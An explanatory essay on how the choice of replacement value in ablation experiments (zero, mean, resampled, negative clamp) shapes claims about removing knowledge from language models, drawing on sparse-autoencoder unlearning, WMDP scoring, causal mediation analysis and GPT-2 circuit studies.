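# Zero, mean, resampled and negative replacement values: what each can show about removing knowledge from a language model

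## Overwriting part of a language model, and four things "removed" can mean

Ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher overwrites the value that one part computes, runs the rest of the network, and compares the result with the unmodified network's output. Some researchers also hope to use ablation to remove dangerous knowledge from language models, where the choice of replacement value matters a great deal. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) set one biology-related feature of a small Gemma model from Google to zero, and the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly, with probability above 0.99. When they set the same feature to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with the same near certainty.

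Whether either result shows that the model had lost the knowledge depends on what a feature is, what values of zero and −20 mean for it, and which meaning of "removed" is intended.

### The residual stream, attention heads and features

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as a fixed code for the token, and every layer adds something to it. At any depth the stream is therefore a plain sum:

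$$h = e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_j m_j$$

Here $e$ is the starting code, the $a_i$ are the outputs of the attention heads so far, and the $m_j$ are the outputs of the MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between tokens by taking a weighted average over the vectors of the current token and earlier ones, transforming it, and adding the result to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one token's vector at a time. A "component" is any such part that a researcher can overwrite. Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 heads and MLP blocks in one two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 1,188 in the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

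Deleting a component removes its term from the sum of contributions, but it also changes what every later component computes, because each takes the altered sum as its input. Other components may have put overlapping information into the stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it.

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and a single vector in the stream can carry many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to pull those concepts apart. It rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet,

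$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's decoder direction, and $f_i$ is its activation, or how strongly the feature is present. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so an activation is never negative. A penalty during training pushes most activations to exactly zero. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, out of sets of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million. The smaller SAE used in the bat example had about 16,000 features, with around 20 active at a time. Many features track a recognisable topic. For example, one of Templeton and colleagues' features is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.

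To overwrite one feature, a researcher picks a reference value $c$, the number that will stand in for the feature's own activation $f$, and shifts the stream along that feature's direction $d$:

$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d$$

The edit leaves everything else in $h$ unchanged at that point, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct (up to 35% of the variance in Templeton and colleagues' case). Suppose $d$ has length 1 and $f$ is 4 on some token. Setting $c = 0$ moves the stream back 4 units, to where the feature is absent. Setting $c = -20$ moves it back 24 units, 20 of them past where the feature is absent. On a token where $f$ is already 0, setting $c = 0$ changes nothing.

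### Four reference values

$A(x)$ is the value a component takes on input $x$. An ablation runs the model on $x$ with a reference value in place of $A(x)$. The formulas below for zero, mean and resample ablation follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). The negative clamp is the procedure Farrell and colleagues used.

| Reference value | What replaces $A(x)$ | Depends on $x$? |
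|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | No |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$, the average over a stated set of inputs $D$ | No |
| Resample, random | $A(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random from $D$ | No |
| Resample, matched | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a near copy of $x$ | Yes |
| Negative clamp | $-k$ if $f(x) > 0$; otherwise no change | Yes, through whether the feature fires |

Resample ablation has two rows because a random draw brings in a value from an unrelated input, while a matched draw uses an input that differs in only one respect. To study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, suggest running the model on "The key" and writing in the value that a component takes on "The keys". Only grammatical number differs between the two inputs, so a change in the verb can be attributed to number and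 little else. However, somebody has to construct the pairs by hand, and for many topics it isn't obvious what the matched input should be.

Li and Janson point out that a replacement can hurt performance in two ways. Deletion removes information that later components use, while spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in its training. A measured drop in accuracy combines both effects, in proportions that depend on the replacement value.

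### Zero for a feature and zero for a head

Mueller and colleagues object that zero, though it looks neutral, "has no inherent meaning in an activation". For attention heads they seem to be right. A head's output is a transformed weighted average with positive weights that sum to one, so it is exactly zero only by coincidence. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector to the stream on every input, plus a small part that varies. Later layers were trained with that constant vector present. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes the constant vector too. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zeroing even an irrelevant head can push later components off-distribution, meaning into activations unlike any that natural inputs produce. In its experiments, zero ablation was too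 aggressive, and the stripped-down model had to keep more components to perform well.

The objection is much weaker for an SAE feature, because zero is the value the feature takes on most tokens and represents the absence of the topic. If a feature fires on one token in a hundred, with an average activation of 4 when it does, its mean over ordinary text is 0.04, and a random resample gives 0 ninety-nine times out of a hundred. Zero, mean and random resample ablation are therefore nearly the same intervention on such a feature, provided that $D$ is ordinary text (over virology papers the mean could be much higher). The negative clamp differs from all three because no input gives the feature an activation of −20.

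So a finding that "zero ablation had no effect" means that the model withstood an unusual disturbance if a head was zeroed, but that it did just as well with the topic marked as absent if a feature was zeroed.

### Testing for hazardous knowledge

Behaviour is what a model outputs on the prompts tested. A capability is what it could output under some prompt, perhaps with some help. Knowledge is the information in its weights, whether or not any prompt brings it out. A model's behaviour may not show its capabilities, as when it refuses a question it could answer. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn against reading too much into features for deception, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

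Tests of removal nearly always measure behaviour and infer the rest. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 expert-written questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, including 1,273 on biology. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. Each question has four options, A to D, and the option the model scores highest counts as its answer. Li and colleagues note that a model that answers many questions correctly is not necessarily dangerous, because it may lack the reasoning to turn the facts into a weapon.

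With four options, uniform guessing is right one time in four, so the floor for a guesser is 25% and not 0%. This changes how large a drop looks. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, subtract the guessing rate before they compare:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.25}$$

For example, *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9%. The model kept 63% of its raw accuracy, but 37% of its accuracy above what guessing would score.

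A model that knows no biology can still score above 25% by always choosing the longest option, which Farrell and colleagues found is correct in 42% of the biology questions. They therefore counted a question only if the model got it right under all 24 orderings of the four options. The Gemma model answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly under ordinary scoring, but only 172 under all 24 orderings. It still got 39 of those 172 right in every ordering when the researchers left the question out of the prompt.

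WMDP also comes with two kinds of text. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove; for biology, Li and colleagues collected the research papers behind the questions. The retain set represents what the model should keep, and for this they used general Wikipedia text. Methods that retrain a model use both sets as training data, while methods that suppress SAE features use them to choose which features to suppress. Farrell and colleagues measured how often each feature fires on each set, discarded features that fire on more than about 1% of retain tokens, and selected the remaining features that fire most often on the forget set. (The literature, including *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), calls this firing rate "sparsity", although a higher number means a less sparse feature.) *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes the same selection method, followed by a negative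 clamp.

The forget set matches the questions only loosely. *SHRED* (2026) reports that at least one of the longer keywords from the correct answer appeared in the forget texts for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of these matches were coincidences of wording. A method could therefore erase everything the forget set taught and still leave a model scoring well above 25%.

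### Editing activations and editing weights

Substituting any of the four reference values edits activations while the model runs. It doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers set by training and stored in the model file. Farrell and colleagues state that their method changes the output but the weights still contain the original knowledge. Khoriaty and colleagues add that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch such an edit off. The edit may still be a useful safeguard for a company that serves a model over the internet without releasing the weights.

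Other methods change the weights themselves. One is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues released with WMDP. It retrains a few layers on an objective with two terms. The first pushes activations on the forget set away from their normal values, and the second penalises drift on the retain set.

The two kinds of edit can be closer than they sound. One step of Das and Roy's method multiplies a weight matrix $W$ so that it ignores certain directions. For a single direction $q$ of length 1, at full strength, the algebra is

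$$W(I - qq^{\top})\,h = W\big(h - (q \cdot h)\,q\big)$$

The edit on the left permanently changes the weights, while the one on the right subtracts $q$ from the input to that one matrix at run time. Their outputs are identical on every prompt, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. Only the weight edit removes the matrix's response to $q$ from the file an attacker might obtain, and other matrices may still hold something equivalent. Changed weights are therefore not proof of erasure either, and Das and Roy report that strong enough retraining partly restored the capability.

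### Four claims

"We removed the knowledge" can mean at least four things, listed below from weakest to strongest, each with an example about the bat question. The labels are not standard terms, and the sorting is only for clarity.

1. Output claim: the output changed. "With the feature at −20, the model picks option C instead of option A."
2. Contribution claim: the component normally helps to produce the answer. "In the unedited model, this feature raises the probability of option A."
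3. Route claim: nothing else in the model can produce it. "Without this feature, the model has no other way of getting from the question to option A."
4. Erasure claim: the weights no longer hold it. "The fact is gone from the weights, and only teaching it afresh would bring it back."

An output claim needs one run with the edit and one without. A contribution claim is harder to support, because almost any large enough disturbance lowers accuracy. In five models, Li and Subramani zeroed the sets of heads and MLP blocks that seemed most important for each of six tasks. When they picked the sets by one method, zeroing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's set. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. They also zeroed random sets of the same size and make-up, which gives some idea of how much of a drop is general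 damage.

To support a route claim, researchers have to rule out substitute routes, and there may be many. When Das and Roy ranked the modules of Qwen3-8B by their causal effect on WMDP answers, the top fifth accounted for about 58% of the total effect, so many other modules also contributed to the answers. An erasure claim is stronger still, because a model could lose every working route to a fact while its weights still hold most of what is needed to rebuild one.

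The −20 result in Gemma supports an output claim. The zero result doesn't support a contribution claim for that question, but it doesn't refute one either, because other components might have made up for the missing feature. Neither result can support an erasure claim, since the weights were the same in both runs.

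## What mediation analysis says about reference levels, direct and indirect effects, and positivity

Mediation analysis is a set of methods for finding out how much of one variable's effect on another runs through a third. In an example from *Causation, mediation and explanation* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2016), smoking causes heart disease partly by raising blood pressure. Smoking is the exposure $A$, heart disease is the outcome $Y$, and blood pressure is the mediator $M$. An ablation experiment has the same structure. The model's input is the exposure, the component the researcher overwrites is the mediator, and a measure of the model's answer is the outcome. When Farrell and colleagues set a biology feature to 0 and then to −20, they held a mediator at two levels.

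### Direct and indirect effects

$Y(a,m)$ is the outcome when the exposure is $a$ and the mediator is $m$, and $M(a)$ is the value the mediator takes by itself when the exposure is $a$. In *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) write that Robins and Greenland first described mediation this way in 1992.

An invented example will make the definitions concrete. Let $a=1$ be a question about a hazardous topic and $a=0$ a neutral question, both followed by the same answer options. The mediator is an SAE feature for the topic, with $M(1)=10$ and $M(0)=0$. The outcome is the answer margin, meaning the score of the correct option minus the score of its closest rival:

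$$Y(1,m) = 4 + 0.2m, \qquad Y(0,m) = 0$$

On the topic question, the rest of the model contributes a margin of 4, and the feature adds 0.2 per unit of activation. The options are unrelated to the neutral question, so its margin is 0 regardless of the feature's activation.

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(m) | $Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)$ | 4 + 0.2m |
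| Natural direct effect (NDE) | $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))$ | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In a study of people, each of these would be an average over a population.

The controlled direct effect (CDE) holds the mediator at the same level under both exposures, so any remaining difference must come through other paths. The analyst chooses the level, and each level has its own CDE, as Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*. The natural direct effect (NDE) uses the value the mediator takes without the exposure, so the analyst doesn't choose a level. "Direct" is slightly misleading in both cases. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, use it for every path that avoids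 the chosen mediator, however many other variables lie along the way. In a language model, the "direct" effect of a question may run through hundreds of attention heads and MLP blocks.

Indirect effects need a different approach, because no variable can be held constant to block the direct path. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, solved this by keeping the exposure fixed and changing the mediator to the value it would have had under the other exposure.

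The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings in this literature. Pearl uses it for the effect of changing the mediator while the exposure stays at baseline, which Peña (2023), in *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls "natural (or pure)". The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses it for the effect of the same change when the exposure is present. From here on, NIE means VanderWeele's effect and PIE (pure indirect effect) means Pearl's.

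The gap between them is the mediated interaction:

$$\text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(1)) + Y(0,M(0))$$

This term is 2 in the example, because the feature raises the margin on the topic question and has no effect on the neutral one. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the term can hold important clinical information, though statisticians often treat it as a nuisance.

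For ablation experiments, it also determines whether the direction of a swap matters. Suppose a researcher runs the model on the topic question but replaces the feature's value with its value from the neutral question. This is matched resample ablation, and the margin drops by 2, which is the NIE. A colleague does the reverse, running the neutral question with the feature's value from the topic question. The margin doesn't change, so the PIE is 0, and the colleague might conclude that the feature has no effect on the answer. Both measurements are correct, but the feature only helps when the rest of the model is already processing the topic, which it isn't in the second experiment.

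Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They prompted versions of GPT-2 with text such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". In one example, the ratio rose from 0.14 to 13.1 when they changed "nurse" to "man". To see which neurons mediated the effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man" instead. They call the resulting change the natural indirect effect, which is Pearl's term for the PIE. They made similar swaps on attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In a small GPT-2, swapping 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as swapping all of them.

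Vig and colleagues also found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the model isn't linear. The total effect equals NDE + PIE + mediated interaction, so the interaction must have been small on those prompts. Other researchers have since measured interactions between GPT-2 heads. In the invented example, NDE + PIE is only 4, which leaves out a third of the total effect.

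### The reference level in the four-way decomposition

VanderWeele splits the total effect into four parts, which Gao, Li and Luo (2022) set out in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*:

$$\text{TE} = \text{CDE}(m^*) + \text{INT}_{\text{ref}}(m^*) + \text{INT}_{\text{med}} + \text{PIE}$$

$\text{INT}_{\text{med}}$ is the mediated interaction. The other interaction term, the reference interaction, is the difference between the natural direct effect and the controlled one:

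$$\text{INT}_{\text{ref}}(m^*) = \text{NDE} - \text{CDE}(m^*)$$

*The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* explains the four parts with a medical example. Smoking can widen the venules (small veins), and both smoking and wide venules may lead to stroke. The CDE is the effect of smoking that doesn't involve wide venules. The reference interaction comes from smoking combined with the venule width a person would have without smoking, and the mediated interaction comes from smoking combined with the widening it causes. The PIE is the effect that widening would have in someone who didn't smoke.

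Gao and colleagues describe $m^*$ as "an arbitrarily chosen fixed reference level". Moving it shifts amounts between the CDE and the reference interaction, and leaves the total unchanged. It does change another quantity that VanderWeele builds from the same parts, the portion eliminated, which is how much of the total effect disappears when the mediator is fixed at $m^*$:

$$\text{PE}(m^*) = \text{TE} - \text{CDE}(m^*) = \text{INT}_{\text{ref}}(m^*) + \text{INT}_{\text{med}} + \text{PIE}$$

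In the example this is $2 - 0.2m^*$. If the feature is at 0 on 80% of inputs and at 10 on the other 20%, its mean is 2, and the four-way split looks like this:

| $m^*$ | CDE | INT_ref | INT_med | PIE | Portion eliminated | Share of TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 (mean) | 4.4 | −0.4 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 27% |
| −20 (clamp) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| −30 (clamp) | −2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 133% |

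Although the model is the same in every row, someone who reported only the last column could present this feature as a minor contributor or as the whole explanation, depending on the row they chose.

Zero is special here only because the feature is zero on the neutral question. Whenever $m^* = M(0)$, the reference interaction vanishes and the portion eliminated equals the NIE. An attention head's output on the neutral question is almost never zero, so by the same reasoning that output is a better replacement value than zero.

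Most ablation studies don't quite measure the portion eliminated. They run the topic question with and without the edit and report the drop, $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,m)$. The portion eliminated also subtracts whatever the same edit does to the neutral question:

$$\text{PE}(m) = \big[Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,m)\big] - \big[Y(0,M(0)) - Y(0,m)\big]$$

The second bracket is zero in the example, but an edit that does general damage to the model would lower the margin on both questions. A researcher who tested only the topic question would count that damage as lost knowledge. A negative clamp also acts only where the feature fires, so it leaves the feature at 0 on the neutral question. Comparing the two clamped runs therefore gives $Y(1,-20) - Y(0,0)$, not CDE(−20). These two quantities are equal in the example only because the neutral margin doesn't change.

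### Why a share above 100% means an opposite push

At −30, the portion eliminated is 133% of the total effect. It exceeds 100% exactly when the CDE is negative, which means that asking the topic question lowers the margin under the edit. This could happen even with a natural replacement value. If the rest of the model pushed towards a wrong option and the feature normally outweighed it, removing the feature would be enough to make the CDE negative.

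The row for zero rules that out in the example. With the feature absent, the rest of the model still gives the correct option a margin of 4. At −30 the margin is −2, and the difference of 6 comes entirely from the 30 units below zero, at 0.2 each, which push the model towards a wrong option. In Li and Janson's terms, this part of the drop is spoofing rather than deletion.

The same push is present at −20, but it is easier to miss because the share is exactly 100%, which looks like complete removal. The rest of the model still contributes its margin of 4, and the clamp cancels it by contributing −4. A share above 100% is therefore a warning sign, but a share of 100% or less does not guarantee that the push is absent. Comparing the clamp with zero is more informative, and in this example it shows that everything the clamp eliminates beyond the first 33% is cancellation.

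### Margins and right answers

Tests of hazardous knowledge usually count right answers, which makes the choice of replacement matter in another way. Suppose a strict test counts an answer as correct only if the margin exceeds 4.2. The unedited model passes easily, with a margin of 6. The replacements then give very different results:

- Under zero ablation the margin is always 4, so accuracy is 0%.
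- Under mean ablation the margin is always 4.4, so accuracy is 100%.
- Under random resampling the margin is 4 on the 80% of draws that are zeros and 6 on the 20% that are tens, so accuracy is 20%.

The average margin under resampling is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4, the same as under mean ablation. Accuracy still differs by 80 percentage points between the two methods, because the mean is just above the cut-off on every run, while most individual draws are just below it. If the margin were a curved function of the feature instead of a straight line, the average margins could differ too.

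The result depends on the cut-off as much as on the replacement value. With an ordinary cut-off of 0, the correct option only has to come first. Zero, mean and resample ablation then all leave accuracy at 100%, while a clamp at −30 reduces it to 0%. Farrell and colleagues saw the same pattern on the bat question, and in the example it arises with a feature that contributes a third of the effect.

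### Positivity in a study of dating violence

To estimate the effects in the first table from records of people, a researcher needs positivity, which means that every combination of exposure and mediator that the effect refers to has a non-zero probability within each subgroup $C$ of people with the same background. The condition must hold within each subgroup because the analysis compares people who share a background.

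Chatton and colleagues checked the condition for each effect in a survey of 6,224 university students in the United States, Canada and Europe. The exposure was violence in childhood, which 1,175 students reported. The outcome was violence towards a dating partner, and the mediator was religiosity on a scale from 1 to 4. Their program split the students into subgroups by background, such as age, family income and parents' education, and flagged any subgroup in which a required value was too rare. The threshold for "too rare" was slightly above zero because a value that almost nobody has is nearly as unhelpful as one that nobody has.

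| Effect | What must occur in each subgroup | Subgroups in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Both exposures | 0 |
| CDE(4) | Also religiosity 4, under both exposures | 14 |
| NDE and NIE | Also, among exposed students, every level found among unexposed ones | 10 |
| PIE | Also, among unexposed students, every level found among exposed ones | 0 |

The CDE in the second row compares how students with and without violent childhoods would fare if all of them were highly religious. Thirteen of the 14 problem subgroups were among students who reported childhood violence. One of those 13 consisted of 57 students whose parents had below-average schooling. Only 2% of them were highly religious, just under the group's 2.1% threshold. The last two rows show that positivity can fail for the NIE and hold for the PIE in the same data, because the two effects require opposite combinations of exposure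 and mediator.

A positivity violation can be random or structural. It is random when the combination is possible but too few people in the sample have it. Chatton and colleagues judged that this was probably the case for the 57 students, because people can be devout whatever schooling their parents had. They used a method that extrapolates from similar students, and estimated that childhood violence multiplied the odds of dating violence by 1.87 at high religiosity. If the combination can't occur at all, the violation is structural. No statistical procedure can repair that, so the researcher has to change the population or the question.

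Nguyen and colleagues describe a fictional health system whose managers want to know how well a programme for bipolar patients would work if every patient made the best possible use of medical care, scored as 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. The managers doubt that 5 is realistic for everyone, and it turns out that headquarters only meant the level of similar patients without psychiatric disorders. The analysis then gives each patient a random value from that group's range instead. The result is a "generalized direct effect", which uses a distribution in place of a single level $m$. Random resample ablation likewise replaces a component's activations with values drawn at random from a distribution.

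### Positivity for the values written into a feature

A clamp at −30 is a structural violation of positivity, because no prompt gives a feature a negative activation. It is less clear whether the clamp also moves the residual stream outside its natural range, because the stream may naturally lie some distance in the direction opposite to the feature's while the ReLU keeps the activation at zero. For a given feature, a researcher could check whether the stream ever lies as far out as the clamp puts it.

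The mean has a milder problem, which is that no input in the example sets the feature to its mean of 2, only to 0 or 10. Real activations take many values, so a real feature might well reach 2, but a head's output is a long vector, and the average of thousands of these will hardly ever match one the head produces. Still, the mean lies among the natural values, while −30 lies outside them. Estimating what happens at 2 from what happens at 0 and 10 is interpolation, which tends to be safer than extrapolation. It can still go wrong if the later layers respond to the feature only above some cut-off.

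Positivity requires the replacement value to occur given the exposure, which here is text about the topic. Zero can fail this requirement even though it is the feature's value on most text. If the feature fires on every question about virology, it is never zero on a virology question. Zeroing it then leaves many other signs of virology in the stream with this one missing, a combination the model may never have processed. If the feature misses some virology questions, the combination does occur, and the researcher can check how the model answers those questions. Random resampling has the same weakness. Every value it draws is natural for some input, but in the example 80% of the draws pair topic text with a zero.

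Taken strictly, positivity fails for any ablation that changes a feature's value. The input determines a model's activations, so for one exact prompt the feature has one possible value, and every other value has probability zero. Positivity can hold only for a coarser description of the input, such as "a question about virology", and the researcher has to decide how coarse.

### What is at stake when any value can be set

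In epidemiology, positivity is a condition for estimating an effect from data. If nobody in a subgroup is highly religious, the average outcome of its highly religious members is undefined, and an estimate has to rely on something other than their observed outcomes. A language model doesn't have this problem. Vig and colleagues note that they can run the model on the same input under any intervention they can think of, whereas a doctor never sees what the same patient would have done on a different drug. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, similarly contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and set the variables inside a network with perfect precision.

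Confounding is also less of an obstacle in a language model. Chatton and colleagues warn that natural effects are not really appropriate for their data, because childhood violence also causes post-traumatic stress, which may affect both religiosity and dating violence. In general, natural effects can't be recovered from data when the exposure causes a variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Networks contain many such variables, because early layers respond to the input and feed both the feature being studied and those that compete with it. But a researcher can run the model with the feature overwritten and everything else left to respond.

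So CDE(−30) = −2 is computed directly from the example model, without bias or extrapolation. But because −30 violates positivity, that result may not describe how the model normally works. The example assumes that $4 + 0.2m$ holds for every $m$. A real model might follow such a line between 0 and 10, where training shaped its responses, but behave quite differently at −30, a value it never reached in training. Some researchers have built models with known pathways to test how misleading off-distribution activations are.

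How much this matters depends on the claim. "With the feature at −30, the model picks a wrong option" is an output claim, and it is true even if −30 is an unnatural value. That may be all a company needs from a safeguard. A contribution claim is about the unedited model, in which the feature is never at −30. The result at −30 is therefore weak evidence for a contribution claim, unless the researcher can show that the later layers respond the same way at −30 as they do over the natural range.

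### Which intervention "feature absent" refers to

Mediation analysis also requires consistency, which means that the outcome at a given level of the exposure or mediator must not depend on how the variable came to be at that level. This requirement applies to networks as well as people. Daniel and colleagues connect it to well-defined interventions. Similarly, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) treats a natural direct effect as empirically meaningful only if it is clear how someone would carry out the intervention in practice.

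Pearce and Vandenbroucke object to the requirement, arguing that tying causes to possible interventions would stop epidemiologists from studying the effects of high blood pressure or diabetes, which nobody assigns to a patient. This seems a fair worry about medicine, but it applies less to a network, where the researcher has always made a specific edit and only needs to report it.

"The feature is absent" could describe several edits:

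- setting the feature's activation to 0 on the last token of the question, or on every token;
- removing everything in the stream that points along the feature's direction, $h - (d \cdot h)\,d$, which also removes what other, overlapping features put there;
- writing in the activation from a matched question on another topic;
- making any of these changes at one layer, after which later layers may rebuild the signal, or at all of them.

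If the feature's activation is 10 but the stream extends 13 units along the feature's direction, zeroing the activation moves the stream by 10 units, while removing the direction moves it by 13. The two edits may give different results, so a statement about what happens when the feature is "absent" may be true of one edit and false of the other.

Engineers can also design a network so that zero has a fixed meaning. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) built networks that pass everything through a layer of labelled concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft controller. These networks are not language models. Each concept has a vector, and training pushes its length towards zero when the concept is absent. The output layer has no constant terms, so a zero vector contributes nothing to the output. Rountree and colleagues say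 that zero is a valid reference because of this architecture, not because zeros occur in the data.

Even there, they prove that zeroing a concept is different from deleting it. The output layer takes a weighted average over concepts, with weights that depend on each concept's score. A zeroed concept has a score of 0, so it still gets a share of the weight. For example, if zeroing one of four concepts leaves all four with a score of 0, each gets a quarter of the weight. Deleting that concept would instead give the other three a third each. An SAE feature has only part of this guarantee. A zero activation adds nothing along the feature's direction, but researchers fit the SAE to a finished model, whose own training did not tie zero activation to the absence of the topic.

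Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state their estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question), the kind of intervention they used, and the other explanations their evidence leaves open. For example, if overwriting a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, researchers can claim that the intervention has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would survive a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals).

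Joshi and colleagues also say that claims about what the same prompt would have produced under an intervention nobody observed are largely unverifiable. Vig and colleagues can run any intervention they like, but the two views seem compatible if they concern different claims. Once a researcher has specified an edit's layer, token and value, running it shows what the model would have done. It is much harder to verify what the model would have done "without the concept of virology", because nobody has an independent way to tell which edit removes that concept.

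Stating the estimand in full would also have prevented an apparent contradiction in the invented example. The portion eliminated is a third of the effect at a reference level of 0 and all of it at a reference level of −20, so "the feature accounts for a third of the effect" and "the feature accounts for all of the effect" conflict only when the level is left out.

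## One task in GPT-2 measured with six replacement values

Many comparisons of replacement values use the same small test of English. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives something. It can be solved by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gave the right name a higher raw score than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

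The task suits ablation because matched inputs are easy to build. For example, "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to" has the same grammar as a task prompt, but no name occurs twice, so no single name is the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues had found zero ablation noisy, and they used three-name sentences like this one to compute the averages for mean ablation. A mean preserves whatever the sentences have in common. One name always occurs twice in the original sentences, so their average would still contain the signal that a name is repeated, which is a large part of the solution. Averaging over three-name sentences leaves that signal out.

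### Six values for 156 components

In 2024, Li and Janson used this task to measure the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, under six replacement values. The first three were zero, the mean over the task's sentences, and a random resample from those sentences. The fourth, counterfactual ablation, was their name for matched resampling, and took the component's value from a three-name version of the same sentence. The fifth, counterfactual-mean ablation, used the average over three-name sentences. The sixth, optimal ablation, which they proposed, used the constant that leaves the ablated model's predictions closest to the original model's. They searched for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

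The sentences differ in length, so a mean taken separately at each position would cover only a single sentence at the last position of the longest sentence. That mean would reveal which sentence it was, so Li and Janson pooled the late positions into one mean.

They measured damage as a gap, $\Delta$, which is the average KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's. For original probabilities $p$ and ablated probabilities $q$,

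$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The gap is 0 when the two agree and grows as they differ more. It measures change, which is not always a loss of ability. Wang and colleagues found two heads that make the right name less likely, and ablating one could improve the model's answers while still producing a positive gap.

### Total ablation and the least damaging constant

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and so carries no information about the sentence the model is processing. Ablation with zero, either mean, a random resample or the optimal constant is total. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because its replacement comes from the three-name sentence, which keeps the place, the object and the wording of the original.

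Among total ablations, the optimal constant gives the smallest possible gap. To see why, let $g(a)$ be the average damage when the component is fixed at $a$ on every sentence. The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value that minimises $g$, so $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*)$. Any other total ablation uses some replacement $A$, which may be random. Because $A$ is independent of the input, the runs in which $A$ happens to equal $a$ contain an ordinary mix of sentences, and their average damage is $g(a)$. The overall gap is an average of such values, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it:

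$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\geq\; g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement there depends on the sentence, so the runs with $A = a$ are no longer an ordinary mix of sentences. In the extreme case, where the matched sentence is identical to the original, the ablation would do no damage.

The bound gives a way to separate deletion from spoofing. Every total ablation deletes all of the component's information about the input. Li and Janson therefore reason that if one total ablation does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from false information.

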